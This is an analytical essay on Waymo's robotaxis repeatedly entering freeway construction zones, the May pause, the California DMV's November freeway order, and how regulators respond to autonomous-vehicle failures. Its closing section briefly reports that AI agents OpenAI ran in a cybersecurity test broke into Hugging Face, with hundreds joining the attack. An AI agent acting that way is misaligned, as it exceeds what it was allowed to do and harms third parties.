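Waymo opened freeway rides to some customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Over the following months, its cars drove into closed construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Parks's *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo told NHTSA that its software did not recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and that in the Bay Area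 it either prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

Waymo stopped freeway rides on 19 May 2026. On the same day, a passenger posted on X that a Waymo had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police, so it is unclear from the timing whether the company was reacting to the hazard or to the publicity. In Phoenix, it was probably responding to the hazard. Waymo's safety committee suspended freeway driving there because of the local incidents, and by Koopman's count only one of all 13 events had attracted much news coverage.

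The recall that followed in June, covering 3,871 cars, was Waymo's sixth. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company corrects by updating the software. Earlier recalls addressed low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles, and a problem involving towed vehicles. The three most recent at that point concerned school buses, floods and construction zones, where a car can do something dangerous without hitting anything. Rivers reported two more recalls on a single day in November, one over closed lanes.

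Waymo began to restore freeway rides at the end of July, ten weeks after the pause. Barmann reports that the company had updated how its cars recognised construction scenes and chose routes.

The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off every freeway in the state.

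The department acted because the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Groveman said the cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after restrictions and corrective action in May. Waymo replied that the incident on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

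It is hard to defend calling the failure "isolated" when three cars drove into the same closure and there had been 13 earlier incidents of the same kind. The absence of injuries is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If Waymo's cars have entered construction zones 16 times without hurting anyone, the same reasoning that the rule of three applies to deaths shows that the chance of an injury in any one incursion could still be as high as 17%. A risk of that size would produce 16 harmless incursions in a row about 5% of the time.

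Waymo's low rate of serious crashes doesn't help its case here, because that comparison leaves out freeways.

The failed fix is the best argument for treating Waymo more strictly in November than in May. Suppose that in July an official thought the update had a 90% chance of working. Suppose also that a working update would leave a 5% chance of another incursion within three months, and a useless one a 95% chance. After another incursion, Bayes' rule gives

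chance that the update worked = (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

The official would go from near-confidence to thinking that the update had probably failed.

According to Popa, the DMV's order took effect on 11 November but became public only on 17 November, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it. The DMV therefore does not appear to have acted to impress the public. Publicity may still have had some influence, because the video of the officer swerving in front of the car had circulated widely by 17 November.

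The terms of the order also fit the hazard fairly well. It will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It bars driverless testing on freeways, but Waymo is still testing there with trained people behind the wheel, so it can collect the evidence the DMV wants. By 19 November the company had also paused freeway rides in its other markets, and the DMV had given no date for a decision.

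### How the responses compare

| Case | Hazard | Public reaction | Who acted | Scope | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Cars block junctions | Pictures across social media; call for a hearing | Waymo | All rides in the city | About a day |
| Wuhan, local service, 2026 | Many cars stop at once in traffic | Passengers' complaints in the news | Baidu, during an official investigation | All rides in the city | Four months, then a partial return |
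| China's permit freeze, 2026 | Other fleets may share the weakness | As above | National government | New permits; existing fleets elsewhere kept running | From April at the latest until July |
| Freeway pause, May 2026 | Cars enter construction zones | A passenger's viral post | Waymo | Freeway rides | Ten weeks |
| Freeway order, November 2026 | The same, after a fix | A viral video of a car and the police | California DMV; Waymo extended the pause to other states | Driverless cars on freeways | Since 11 November, with no end date |

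All of these failures attracted a lot of attention, but the official response ranged from leaving Waymo's permits alone to freezing permits across China, so publicity alone doesn't predict what officials will do. They were lenient when an outside event triggered the failure and the company quickly explained it. They were stricter when nobody had explained the failure, or when it happened again after a fix. This pattern favours the view that officials respond to what a failure reveals.

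Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the governments involved also had different powers. San Francisco's supervisors could call a hearing but could not revoke a state permit, while China's national government could stop new permits in every city. If San Francisco had controlled permits, it might have used that power after the blackout. The two mass stoppages were broadly similar failures in different political systems, but the companies and causes also differed.

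A collision in January 2026 supports the same reading. A Waymo struck a child near a school, the sort of event one would expect to cause the most anger. Parks reports that NHTSA and the NTSB were both investigating it, but Waymo kept its service. California imposed its toughest restriction on the company ten months later, over closures where its cars had hit nobody.

### A limit on some roads and a halt to all service

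Restrictions reported as "bans" vary widely in how much service they stop. California's order affects only freeways. Waymo offered freeway rides in just five of its 15 metropolitan areas, and it still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. Passengers in Wuhan lost the whole service for four months, and California's suspension of Cruise in 2023 stopped all of that company's driverless rides in the state.

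The narrower kind of restriction keeps the cars running where their safety record is strongest. But a freeway ban will lead some passengers to take a slower route through the city and others to drive themselves, and freeways are safer per mile than other roads. The ban may therefore slightly raise the risk for passengers to protect road workers. That seems fair, since the passengers, unlike the workers, chose the ride, but the DMV could justify the ban better if it published an estimate of both risks.

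Narrow restrictions also make the number of restrictions a less reliable measure of backlash. When the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, a moderate worry could easily lead to no formal action. A department that can bar a company from one kind of road will probably act more often and do less damage each time. The number of restrictions might then rise only because officials had become more precise, not because they had become more hostile.

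### New rules and bills

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV approved new rules for driverless vehicles. Police can now cite a company when one of its cars commits a traffic violation, such as an illegal U-turn, with nobody in the driver's seat (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). These citations also create an official record of bad driving that injured nobody, which crash statistics leave out.

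California's rules require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. During an incident, local emergency officials can order companies to keep their cars out of an area, and the companies must act on the order within two minutes. Cars already in the area must leave, and no others may enter. A company whose cars don't comply may face a restriction or suspension of its permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

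This should help when robotaxis drive into the scene of a fire. It might have done little in the blackout or in Wuhan, because a car that is waiting for an overloaded remote team or has lost its connection may be unable to obey the order to leave within two minutes. Requiring companies to show how many stranded cars they can move at once, and how quickly, would be more useful for those failures.

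The April rules are weak evidence of a backlash. They partly implement Assembly Bill 1777, which California passed in 2024, before any of the failures described here. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that the rules also allow companies to test heavy driverless trucks on California's roads, a change that the truck developer Aurora welcomed. Officials who were only reacting to public anger would be unlikely to allow driverless trucks four months after robotaxis jammed San Francisco.

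In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district lies just south of San Francisco, introduced a bill in Congress to set national standards for how driverless-car companies communicate with emergency crews and local officials during emergencies. Mayor Lurie supports it. The bill responds more directly to recent failures than the April rules do, since Mullin proposed it in the same month as the congestion of 4 July. But it would address only coordination, so a company could meet every requirement and still have cars that drive into construction zones.

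### Beyond cars

A similar pattern may be appearing with other autonomous systems. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, a day before its freeway order against Waymo became public. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In both cases the state objected to what a company had failed to prevent, although no one had been physically hurt. But the break-in harmed another company, whereas the freeway incidents were near misses. The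 DMV also acted within a week, while the lawsuit came four months after the attack. California had no permit to restrict, because AI developers don't need one from the state. One lawsuit can't show that officials treat all autonomous systems alike, and how quickly they respond may depend more on their existing powers than on how alarmed they or the public are.
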